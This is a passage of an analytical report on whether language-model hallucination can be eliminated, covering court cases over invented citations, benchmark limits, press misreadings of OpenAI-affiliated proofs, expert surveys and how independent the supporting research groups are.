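The best-known hallucinations occurred in real use rather than in tests. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Many similar cases followed, and by the end of 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds, from courts in many countries.

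In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report it had used a language model to help prepare. The report cited academic work that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

These cases show that hallucinations get past professionals and cause harm. We can't tell from them how often models hallucinate, because nobody knows how many briefs and reports people write with a model's help, how many fabricated citations go unnoticed, or how many of them careful lawyers delete before filing.

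The number of known incidents can rise even while the error rate falls. Suppose that lawyers use a model for 100,000 filings in one year, 1% of these contain an invented case, and courts notice one in ten of them. That makes 100 known incidents. The next year, lawyers use it for 400,000 filings, the share with an invented case falls to 0.5%, and courts, now alert to the problem, notice one in five. That makes 400 known incidents, four times as many, although the error rate has halved.

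Each case also requires a model to make an error and a person to miss it by not checking. A rise in the count might come from people trusting models more, perhaps because the models have become more reliable.

### What a trend can show about a floor

If hallucination were permanent in the strong sense, error rates in useful models would stop falling at some level above zero. Several features of the benchmark tests would make such a floor hard to recognise in their results.

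The first two or three measurements of an error rate are weak evidence of where it will end up. Suppose two companies' models both start with an error rate of 24%. The first company's rate halves with each generation of models, toward zero. The second company's rate can never fall below 2%, and only the part above 2% halves each time.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 24% | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
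| Floor of 2% | 24% | 13% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 3.4% |

After one generation, the two differ by a single percentage point. That difference is too small to detect when the question set or the grader changes every few months, and most companies have results on an unchanged test for only two or three models.

A test can also have its own minimum error rate. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to have an error rate of 1%. Wrong reference answers were one reason for building SimpleQA Verified, and Artificial Analysis corrected errors in its questions for version 1.1.

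Automated graders also make mistakes. Monperrus gave five models a list of known false statements about him and asked them to find these in the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, finding 87.5% of them, and nearly everything it flagged was a real match. Claude Opus 4.5 found 92%, but more than a quarter of what it flagged was not a real match. Such mistakes hardly matter when the model being graded is wrong 20% of the time, but when it is wrong 0.1% of the time, they could account for most of the errors in the results.

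Benchmark designers also keep error rates up by replacing questions that the leading models answer correctly with harder ones, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Error rates on the latest benchmark may therefore stay at 10% or 20% indefinitely, even as models make fewer mistakes on the questions people actually ask. Errors would persist across successive benchmarks whether or not there is a minimum error rate that models can't get below.

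Current tests are too small to confirm very low error rates. If a model makes no errors on *N* randomly chosen questions, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*N*. For the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, that limit is one in a thousand. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million questions with reliable answers. Answers about an elevator's capacity or a drug's dosage may need that much assurance, which no published benchmark can provide.

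These measurements can more easily refute a claim that error rates have a floor than confirm it. The 4% measured a year later would have refuted a claim made in November 2025 that Google's models must answer wrongly in most of their failures. A single assistant that answered most of what people ask, with an error rate close to zero, would also refute the claim that language models will always hallucinate. No system has done this yet. Fable 5.2 is useful but wrong on 12% of hard questions, and Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong but doesn't fully answer about a third or more of them.

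A plateau would be weaker evidence in the other direction. If error rates on a fixed test with clean labels stopped falling for several years, the cause might be a limit on what language models can do, or developers might be competing on something else. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic's models gained accuracy by attempting more questions, and their error rates went up.

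## What researchers, lab leaders and the press have said

The belief that hallucination is permanent predates the proofs. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press on whether developers could solve the problem in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, published on 1 August 2023, almost four months before Kalai and Vempala released their lower bound. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told him, "This isn't fixable."

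Bender argued, without relying on statistics, that a language model only ever makes things up because it picks one plausible word after another, and that when the result is true, "that is by chance". Bender accepted that developers could make models right more often, but expected the remaining errors to concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. That prediction has held up well. The remark about chance fits base models better than today's assistants, which developers also reward for correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, which a model could not do by luck alone.

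Nobody else quoted in the article went as far as Bender. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said "there will be some rate" at which a model predicts words inaccurately, but she gave no figure and did not rule out a rate near zero. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, which sells AI-written marketing text, doubted that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving. He also called hallucinations "an added bonus" for customers who wanted ideas. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had written in July that he was optimistic that models could learn to distinguish fact from fiction. Yet TechRadar covered the report under the headline *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* and attributed the warning to "experts".

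### Forecasts of a solution

O'Brien also reported a forecast that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made in Delhi in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, had asked him about hallucinated ingredients. Altman thought that developers would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" (between December 2024 and June 2025), and that people would then no longer talk about it.

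Other technology leaders were also optimistic. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted on Twitter in June 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. In March 2024, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told reporters that the problem was solvable if models looked up their answers before giving them. A month later, a former Google researcher made the forecast in the headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, was more cautious, telling The Verge in May 2024 that hallucination was an unsolved problem and, in some ways, an inherent feature of the models.

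None of the deadlines was met. In January 2025, Library Learning Space shared a feature about a 2024 study in which chatbots got about 30% to 90% of references wrong, meaning that at least two of the title, first author and year were incorrect. In April, OpenAI released o3, which hallucinated twice as often as its predecessor on questions about people. In September, Kalai and colleagues wrote in an OpenAI post that hallucination remained "stubbornly hard to fully solve", although GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models. Altman was right that models would improve, and they improved further in 2026, but he was wrong that people would stop talking about the problem. These leaders underestimated how long a solution would take, but the missed deadlines don't show that there is no solution.

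Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at a press briefing on 22 May 2025 that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. He presented this as a suspicion and acknowledged that it depends on how one measures hallucination. He was arguing that hallucination doesn't stand in the way of AI with human-level intelligence, and he gave no date by which it would end. Even if models do hallucinate less often, surprising errors can do more damage than familiar ones, because people tend to check for the mistakes that other people usually make.

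### From "unsolved" to "never"

In April 2024, Scientific American published *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, which brought the diagonal argument of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli to a wide readership. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told the magazine that the proof appeared correct but was too broad to explain particular errors, since models also fail on simple requests. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara was developing a hallucination detector, attributed hallucinations to compression. He said that models train on far more text than they can store and fill the gaps with invented content.

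Kambhampati and Awadallah both recommended combining a model with something that checks its output. Their doubts were about a model working alone, which someone who reads only the headline would miss. Vempala was concerned instead that a less calibrated model might be more factual but write more formulaically.

In June 2025, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* described hallucinations as "a foundational feature of generative AI" that some researchers believe nobody will ever fully fix. The article opened with the charge that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first. Both statements can be true, but only the second means that companies could reduce the problem now.

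*New sources of inaccuracy*, published in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, similarly argues that hallucinations will persist for as long as models work by predicting the next token. This puts too much weight on next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it works word by word, and Wei and colleagues cut a model's error rate by more than half while it still worked by predicting the next token.

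### What surveys and expert reports found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. The survey covers a broader group than news articles, which quote a few people chosen by journalists. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about 20% of them students. Of the respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with universities and 19% with corporate research. Just over half were in North America, and most of the rest were in Asia and Europe.

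Around 60% of those who answered disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. AAAI published this summary but not the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. That number may be well below 475, because respondents could choose their topics and only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If the same share answered the questions on factuality, the result is based on about 260 people.

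The question was about "soon", so the answers don't show how many respondents think hallucination is permanent. Someone who expected a solution in 2035 would also have disagreed. The question also covered a second problem, trustworthiness. AAAI uses that word to include robustness, human values and whether people can understand a system, and 59% of respondents mostly agreed that the concept is ill-defined.

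Factuality as AAAI defines it is easier to achieve than the survey result suggests. AAAI calls a system factual if it "refrains from outputting false statements", so a model that declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer is factual. But as evidence that factuality was "far from solved", AAAI cited SimpleQA, a test on which the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in December 2024. That score measures accuracy, so a model could do badly by declining to answer and still be perfectly factual by AAAI's definition.

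Respondents also rated how important different kinds of research were for factuality. New neural network architectures came first, with 73% rating them important or very important, ahead of external fact-checking tools at 70%. Many researchers therefore seem to see today's networks as part of the problem, though a new architecture trained on the same objective would face the same statistical pressure to hallucinate.

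The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026, drew on a wider group. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, led the work, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The experts concluded that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. This conclusion is about the present and leaves open whether a solution will come later. The same is true of a follow-up discussion among AAAI's panellists, which Smith (2026) introduced that July in *AAAI presidential panel* by calling false outputs "AI's toughest problem".

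### How OpenAI came to "admit" inevitability

The best-known claim that a leading lab accepts that hallucinations are permanent comes from a misreading. On 5 September 2025, OpenAI published its post about the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. The post ended with a list of misconceptions, including that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues replied, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Thirteen days later, Computerworld ran an article by Gyana Swain headlined "OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws".

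The preprint doesn't support that headline. Kalai and colleagues argued that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and they cited three works as examples of the opposing view: the diagonal argument, the Scientific American article that had reported it, and a 2025 news feature. Computerworld had thus reported that OpenAI admitted a position its researchers were arguing against.

Some sentences in the post by Kalai and colleagues are easy to misread in isolation. They explain that patterns can't predict arbitrary, rare facts, which "hence lead to hallucinations". heise online took this to mean that nobody can avoid hallucinations, though its article ended by noting that a model can decline to answer. The passage is about pretraining, and two sentences later Kalai and colleagues add that later stages of training should ideally remove hallucinations. They also wrote that accuracy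 will never reach 100%, which can be misread as saying that models will always make errors, but abstentions lower accuracy too.

The claim soon reached students. On 20 October 2025, in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, McKissock (2025) wrote on a library site at the Illinois Institute of Technology, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". McKissock listed both the preprint and the Computerworld article as sources, but cited Computerworld for the statement that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. The advice to check facts when using AI is sound whether or not hallucinations are inevitable, because current models still make errors.

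Other coverage was more accurate. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions*, from October 2025, reported that the researchers blamed tests that reward guessing and believed that models could avoid hallucination. It also quoted Rebecca Parsons of the consultancy ThoughtWorks, who holds that everything a language model produces is a hallucination and that people find some of these hallucinations useful. By that definition, even a model that never stated a falsehood would always be hallucinating.

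The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 is harder to misread. In its new title, Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers evaluate models, and they present hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They also write that "aligned models should not hallucinate". They still use the phrase "unavoidable errors" in the abstract, for facts that lack repeated support in the training data, but explain in the next sentence that later training aims to correct these errors.

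The confusion continued in September 2026, when Voss (2026) wrote in a news article, *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, that a 2025 mathematical proof had ruled out a complete solution under current architectures. Voss also wrote that legal AI tools still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, but Magesh, Surani and colleagues measured those figures on products from early 2024.

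Vempala, one of the researchers, has also added to the confusion. On 13 November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Vempala as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". A year earlier, Vempala had told an audience that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The two statements are consistent if the newer one is about base models, which are calibrated in the sense the theorem uses, unlike models that abstain when they should. But Vempala also said that a model with gaps in its knowledge may have to guess, which is true only if the model can't say "I don't know". Someone who read only this article could reasonably conclude that a co-author of the *Nature* paper considers the problem permanent.

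### Would people use a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's remedy could work technically but would ruin ChatGPT as a product. Xing wrote that users accustomed to confident answers would leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing added that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service that handles millions of questions a day.

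OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions. InfoQ quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who responded, "Nobody would use something that did that".

The trade looks better in the rest of those figures, where a user who switched from o4-mini to the newer model would get 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones per 100 questions. SimpleQA consists of obscure questions, so the same model would abstain much less often in ordinary use. Xing assumed the 30% for everyday questions rather than measuring it.

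Whether the objection about cost holds depends on the method. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested runs a model three times per question, which would be expensive at ChatGPT's scale. Training a model to abstain, as Wei and colleagues did, adds nothing to the cost of each answer. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model needs much less computation to recognize its limits than to be accurate. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

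The proposal in *Nature* for open rubrics comes closest to a reply to Xing's main point. It would let a company train a model to abstain in ordinary use without losing its place in the rankings. That would remove one commercial reason to prefer guessing, but it would not address Xing's concern that customers may want an answer to everything.

Companies have since released models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that often abstain on hard questions, so evidently not all of them expect caution to drive customers away. It is unclear how many refusals people will tolerate in everyday use, and the number probably differs between markets. Xing expected cautious models to make economic sense in fields such as medicine, finance and chip design, where a wrong answer can cost far more than the computation needed to avoid it.

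## How independent the groups are and what their agreement proves

Articles that call hallucination inevitable often cite several groups at once, which makes the claim more persuasive. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the groups worked independently and whether they are making the same claim.

### Who borrowed from whom

The table below lists the main works. A dash means that a work's method doesn't depend on another work in the table or on an older theorem. The newest work, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), comes from Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft and Apple. It uses Kalai and Vempala's theorem to study how models make scientific discoveries.

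| Work | Institution | Evidence | Claim it supports | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | Microsoft Research, OpenAI, Georgia Tech | Proof | Rate, for calibrated models | Turing's estimate of unseen cases |
| Kalai and colleagues | OpenAI, Georgia Tech | Proof, experiment, survey of benchmarks | Rate, for base models; rejects permanence | Kalai and Vempala's theorem; OpenAI's questions and grader |
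| Miao and Kearns | University of Pennsylvania | Experiment | Rate, in direction only | Kalai and Vempala's prediction and definitions |
| Das and Srivastava | Tata Institute | Proof, small experiment | Rate, for models that make new statements | Kalai and Vempala's framework |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Johns Hopkins, Microsoft, Apple | Proof, experiment | Rate, for models that make discoveries | Kalai and Vempala's theorem |
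| Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli | National University of Singapore | Proof, small experiment | Existence | Cantor's diagonalisation |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Several universities | Proof | Existence; argues against permanence | Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's approach |
| Banerjee and colleagues | United We Care | Attempted proof | Asserts permanence | Theorems of Gödel and Turing |
| Bowen Xu | Temple University | Philosophical argument | Argues for permanence in a changing world | "No Free Lunch" theorem |
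| Kalavasis and colleagues | Yale | Proof | None directly; validity conflicts with full coverage | Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game |
| Karpowicz | Samsung | Proof | None directly; four goals conflict | Green and Laffont's theorem |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Technion, Google | Experiment | None; errors depend on fine-tuning | – |
| Wei and colleagues | Virginia, Meta, Washington | Experiment | None; errors depend on rewards | – |
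| Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic | Study of internal activity | None; recognition affects refusals | – |
| Artificial Analysis | Testing company | Measurement | None; rates differ widely between models | – |

The five works that support the rate claim are Kalai and Vempala's theorem and four works that extend or test it. They involve seven institutions, but fewer than seven groups reached the result separately. Kalai and Vempala alone account for three of the institutions, because Kalai did the research at Microsoft Research and had moved to OpenAI by the 2024 version, while Vempala was at Georgia Tech.

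The same two people then worked on the 2025 preprint and the *Nature* paper. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues treat the older theorem as a special case of their new one, and at one point they call the older work an earlier version of the same paper. The two results therefore come from one research programme and are not separate confirmations.

The people who tested the theorem were also close to those who proved it. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for helpful discussions, and the reviewers' initials match those of Kalai and Vempala. Kearns also helped develop agnostic learning, the theory that Kalai and colleagues use for their bound on poor models. These ties don't make the experiment wrong. Kalai and Vempala were well placed to notice any misuse of their theorem, but they also had a stake in the outcome. The *Nature* paper cites the experiment as largely corroborating the theory,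 so a reader who follows the references can come across the same experiment twice.

Some links between groups are looser. Kalai and colleagues thank Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas, two of the three researchers who wrote the proofs about validity and coverage. The groups therefore knew about each other's ideas, but their proofs use different mathematics, and a conversation doesn't make one depend on the other.

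Bowen Xu, who shares only a surname with the Singapore proof's first author, starts from the debate that the proof began. He accepts its theorems as formally valid but rejects the assumptions behind them, so the two papers are more independent than their similar titles suggest, but neither confirms the other's argument.

For the experiment in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues took the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the answers, including those of GPT-5. Grading biased towards the style of OpenAI's models could distort a comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini. That bias would matter less for the main result, which compares each model's baseline score with its score under the consistency check. Both scores come from the same pair of answers, so overly lenient grading of GPT-5 would have raised both.

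### Many models, one recipe

The models have even more in common than the research on them, because all the leading labs build them by pretraining and then post-training. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by those two stages. If they are right, the labs' models hallucinate for the same reason.

The labs also use many of the same tests. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI has published results on all four. If those tests reward guessing, both companies have the same incentive to build models that guess.

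ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all invented a meaning for PGGB, but because they are built in similar ways, their errors are not three independent signs that language models must invent things. Another similar model making the same error would add a little evidence about what this way of building models produces, but none about whether all language models have to invent things.

Every lab's models hallucinate, but the labs all build them with the same basic method, so this doesn't show whether hallucination is unavoidable or comes from that method. Labs may all use it because no other method produces such capable models, in which case a flaw in it would be hard to escape. A lab gives better evidence when it changes one part of the method, as Google did when its newer models began to abstain on questions that earlier ones would have answered wrongly.

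### When agreement is evidence

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 such cases with Elinor Barber and argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that they are normal in science. Once the necessary knowledge exists and many researchers are working on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it.

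The proofs about hallucination fit this pattern. ChatGPT drew attention to the problem at the end of 2022, and the mathematical tools had been available for decades, so it is not surprising that several groups published proofs within about two years. Their timing does not show that hallucination is permanent. The groups also proved different theorems, whereas the people in Merton's cases found the same thing.

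In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt calls a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways that would fail for different reasons. For example, a sailor who judges the distance to a lighthouse by radar and by the angle to its top can trust the figure more when the two agree, because fog that hides the lamp doesn't distort the radar reading.

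Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion. In his example from biology, a series of mathematical models all seemed to show that natural selection between groups of animals is weak. The biologist Michael Wade found in 1978 that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made such selection look weak. The models differed in their details but agreed largely because of these assumptions.

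*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* contains the kind of argument Wimsatt had in mind. Karpowicz derives a conflict between desirable properties in an auction, then in a model whose components issue forecasts, and finally in a simplified transformer. He calls this recurrence his central evidence that the conflict is structural and not a product of one way of modelling the problem. But in each setting he also chooses the accounting rule that determines how much confidence the components supplied. In the transformer, his rule produces the conflict however the network is divided, but a different rule produces it only when the components disagree. Karpowicz says he hasn't shown that the three results share one mechanism, and that they don't prove failure is inevitable for every model or every question.

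In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004), Franz Dietrich and Christian List modified the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem to account for shared evidence. Under the original theorem, if each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101, and is almost certain to be right with enough jurors.

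Real jurors all see the same evidence. Dietrich and List showed that adding jurors then only makes the majority more likely to interpret that evidence correctly. If the evidence is misleading in one trial out of five, even a million jurors can't be expected to get more than about 80% of verdicts right. Similarly, a hundred commentators who have all read Kalai and Vempala's paper are more likely than one to understand the theorem, but they have no additional evidence that its assumptions describe the world.

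### Five reports or one

To see how much independence can matter, suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 3 to 7. The reader then sees a supporting report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple to 9 to 7, or a probability of 56%.

If five such reports are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by three five times. They become 729 to 7, or a probability of 99%. But if one group did the research and the other four reports repeat it, the reader should multiply only once and stop at 56%. Many cases lie in between:

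| Independent sources behind the five reports | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| 2 | 27 to 7 | 79% |
| 3 | 81 to 7 | 92% |
| 4 | 243 to 7 | 97% |
| 5 | 729 to 7 | 99% |

The five works on the rate claim are partly independent. They share a theoretical framework, but Miao and Kearns trained their own models, and Uzunoglu and colleagues collected separate data on materials and DNA. The factor of three is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much more likely each work would be if the rate claim were true than if it were false. But the calculation shows that treating the works as five independent reports could leave a reader far too confident.

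### Findings that fit both answers

Independence matters only if a finding is more likely under one answer than under another. Leading models would certainly still hallucinate today if hallucination were permanent, but also if it were fixable and nobody had fixed it yet. Finding that a leading model hallucinates therefore doesn't help a reader choose between the two. A reader who put the chance that hallucination is permanent at 30% would have no reason to change that estimate, however many labs reported the same finding.

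The finding does count against a third possibility, that developers have already solved the problem. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to "permanent", 50% to "fixable but not yet fixed" and 20% to "already fixed". One clear hallucination by the best available model rules out "already fixed". The other two rise to 37.5% and 62.5%, but the odds between them are still 3 to 5, and further examples can't change those odds.

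The longer people work on hallucination without fixing it, the more likely it is to be permanent, because a fixable problem becomes less likely to remain unsolved over time. If developers had a 20% chance each year of fixing a fixable problem, a year without success would be 80% likely if hallucination is fixable and certain if it is permanent. A reader who began with a 30% estimate that it is permanent would then move to 35% after one such year and 57% after five. A reader who expected a solution to take decades would move much less. The missed forecasts of 2023 and 2024 are therefore weak evidence that hallucination is permanent. This calculation also ignores partial progress, such as the large fall in some models' error rates.

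The theorems about base models don't help decide whether hallucination is permanent or fixable either. They imply that a model fitted to text will invent facts it hasn't seen, which is true whether or not later training can remove those inventions. Evidence for permanence would have to be hard to explain if the problem were fixable. For example, researchers might find that models with every incentive to abstain still couldn't identify the questions they would get wrong, however much training they received. None of the works in the table has shown this.

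### Checking a proof and repeating an experiment

A correct proof guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold. Uzunoglu and colleagues count four assumptions behind Kalai and Vempala's bound, including that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. A second mathematician who checks the proof can make us more confident that the bound follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold for law, medicine or arithmetic.

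Many repetitions of a theorem don't include a check of the proof. Lecture notes from a 2026 MIT course, for example, state the inequality from the 2025 preprint and refer students to the original paper for the proof. That is a normal way to teach, but the result's appearance in another university's notes adds no evidence for it.

A second group adds more when it proves a similar result from weaker assumptions. Das and Srivastava did this for one part of Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Without the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected probability, Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as training data grows. If unseen statements outnumber facts by a million to one, this bound at 99% confidence guarantees nothing once there are about 10,000 training documents. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't need that assumption and doesn't weaken as data grows, though they still assume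 that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced that remaining assumption, because it makes discovery practically impossible. If every unseen statement is almost certainly false, a model that goes beyond its training data can hardly ever find a new truth. They instead suppose that there is a "frontier" of promising statements, each with a probability of being true that lies between α and β. For statements on this frontier, they prove that

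α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β)

If each promising statement has between a 10% and a 25% chance of being true, a model will produce between three and nine falsehoods for every discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that models that make discoveries must also hallucinate at a proportional rate. But a chemist who asks a model for ten candidate compounds doesn't expect all ten to work. If the model presents them as candidates, the failures aren't confidently stated falsehoods, so they aren't hallucinations in the sense used here.

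They also trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Models trained on data with a higher singleton rate consistently made more discoveries, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala's theorem wasn't designed to explain discoveries, but this result supports the idea behind it, that facts seen once govern how readily a model goes beyond its data.

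Repeating an experiment usually adds more evidence than rechecking a proof, because an experiment can mislead in many more ways. The questions may be unusual, the grader may be biased, or the effect may occur in only one model. When Cavus and colleagues repeated part of the Tsinghua study of hallucination-related neurons, they confirmed the measurement but interpreted it differently because many other neurons carried the same signal. Within a single project, Miao and Kearns found that repeating examples late in training reduced hallucination in T5 but increased it in GPT-2.

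A new experiment adds the most evidence when it changes whatever could have biased the last one. Kalai and colleagues asked each model thousands of questions, so we would learn more from a different question set and a grader from another company than from running the same questions again. The team published its code, and the experiment cost $2,778.56, which many university groups could afford.

### The best case for convergence

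The evidence is strong because researchers using many different methods found the same causes. Kalai and Vempala, with a theorem, and Miao and Kearns, with experiments, traced errors to facts that appear only once in training. Gekhman and colleagues at Google traced them to fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. Wei and colleagues and Shi and colleagues traced them to rewards that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. At Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues found features inside Claude that signal that a name is familiar and can lead the model to answer when it doesn't know the answer.

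These results would not all fail for the same reason. A mistake in Kalai and Vempala's proof wouldn't affect the experiments on rewards, and a biased grader in those experiments wouldn't affect the findings about features inside Claude. They all support the conclusion that current models hallucinate largely because they lack facts and because training teaches them to answer anyway, which makes that conclusion robust by Wimsatt's standard. One shared weakness is that most of the experiments used small models built in the standard way, but the large commercial models also make fewer errors when they abstain more.

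This agreement doesn't extend to whether language models will always hallucinate. Several of these groups identified a cause by changing it and finding that the number of errors changed too. These experiments show that developers have some control over hallucination, but not that they could nearly eliminate it.

A defender of permanence could reply that other methods converge as well. Proofs from statistics, computability theory and economics, along with a philosophical argument about changing worlds, all seem to conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated. If they reached the same conclusion independently, that would be impressive. But they use the same word for different things:

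- Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it differs from the correct answer, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid.
- Das and Srivastava count any statement that the source of the training text could not have produced, even if it is true.
- Karpowicz counts an answer that is more confident than the model's components justify, so a lucky guess can be a hallucination.
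- Bowen Xu counts a wrong generalisation but not an outdated fact.

A model that says it doesn't know a stranger's birthday has therefore hallucinated by the first definition, but it hasn't misled anyone. Each group shows that hallucination is unavoidable under its own definition and assumptions. Together, their conclusions don't prove that a useful assistant must keep telling people falsehoods.

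Narrower claims may have more independent support than the table shows. Das and Srivastava mention work by Wu and colleagues, who used a different framework, drawn from learning theory, and found hallucination inevitable without requiring calibration. Karpowicz describes that result as concerning learning that relies only on the training dataset. It would strengthen the case that training data alone are not enough to prevent hallucination, but it doesn't cover models that can consult other sources.

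### What the authors stand to gain

AI companies sell language models, so they benefit from the view that hallucination is fixable. OpenAI also benefits from the view that benchmarks are partly to blame, because this spreads responsibility across the field. In the company's blog post, Kalai and colleagues describe abstaining as part of humility, which they call one of OpenAI's core values. They also show that a newer OpenAI model makes far fewer errors than an older one, and the scoring they recommend would make that improvement more visible.

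Companies can also benefit from the opposite conclusion, that hallucination is inevitable. A developer facing complaints or lawsuits might prefer to call false answers an unavoidable property of the technology that users should allow for. Companies that sell tools for detecting hallucinations benefit if customers believe that models can't be made reliable on their own. University researchers also have an interest, because a paper that announces an impossibility attracts more attention than one that proves a bound under specific assumptions. Kalai and Vempala put "must hallucinate" in their title but cautioned in the text that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

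In this debate, a researcher's employer is not a very good guide to their conclusions. Researchers at United We Care and Samsung argued that there are fundamental limits, while Suzuki and colleagues, at universities, argued that hallucination can become negligible. Vempala, who works at a university and had support from the US National Science Foundation and a Simons Investigator award, reached the same conclusions as his co-authors at OpenAI. Kalai held his view before he joined OpenAI, although he then worked at Microsoft, which had its own commercial interest in language models.

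Some of the evidence also goes against its publishers' interests. OpenAI's researchers reported that o4-mini, one of the company's own models, answered about three quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. A company is less likely to publish an embarrassing figure if it is false, so such a figure deserves more weight than a promise of improvement. A lab that sells models would probably call the problem fixable whether or not it was, so its opinion alone should barely change how likely a reader thinks a fix is.

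Interests matter less for the proofs than for the experiments. They can influence which assumptions a researcher chooses and how a press office describes the result, but they can't make an invalid step valid. Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical" when Kalai and colleagues had only the 2025 preprint, so a sceptic could check the whole argument without trusting any data from OpenAI. The later experiment involved more choices, including the models, questions, grader and method for reducing errors. Outsiders can vary each of these using the published code, and a result that held up under those changes would no longer depend on OpenAI's judgement.
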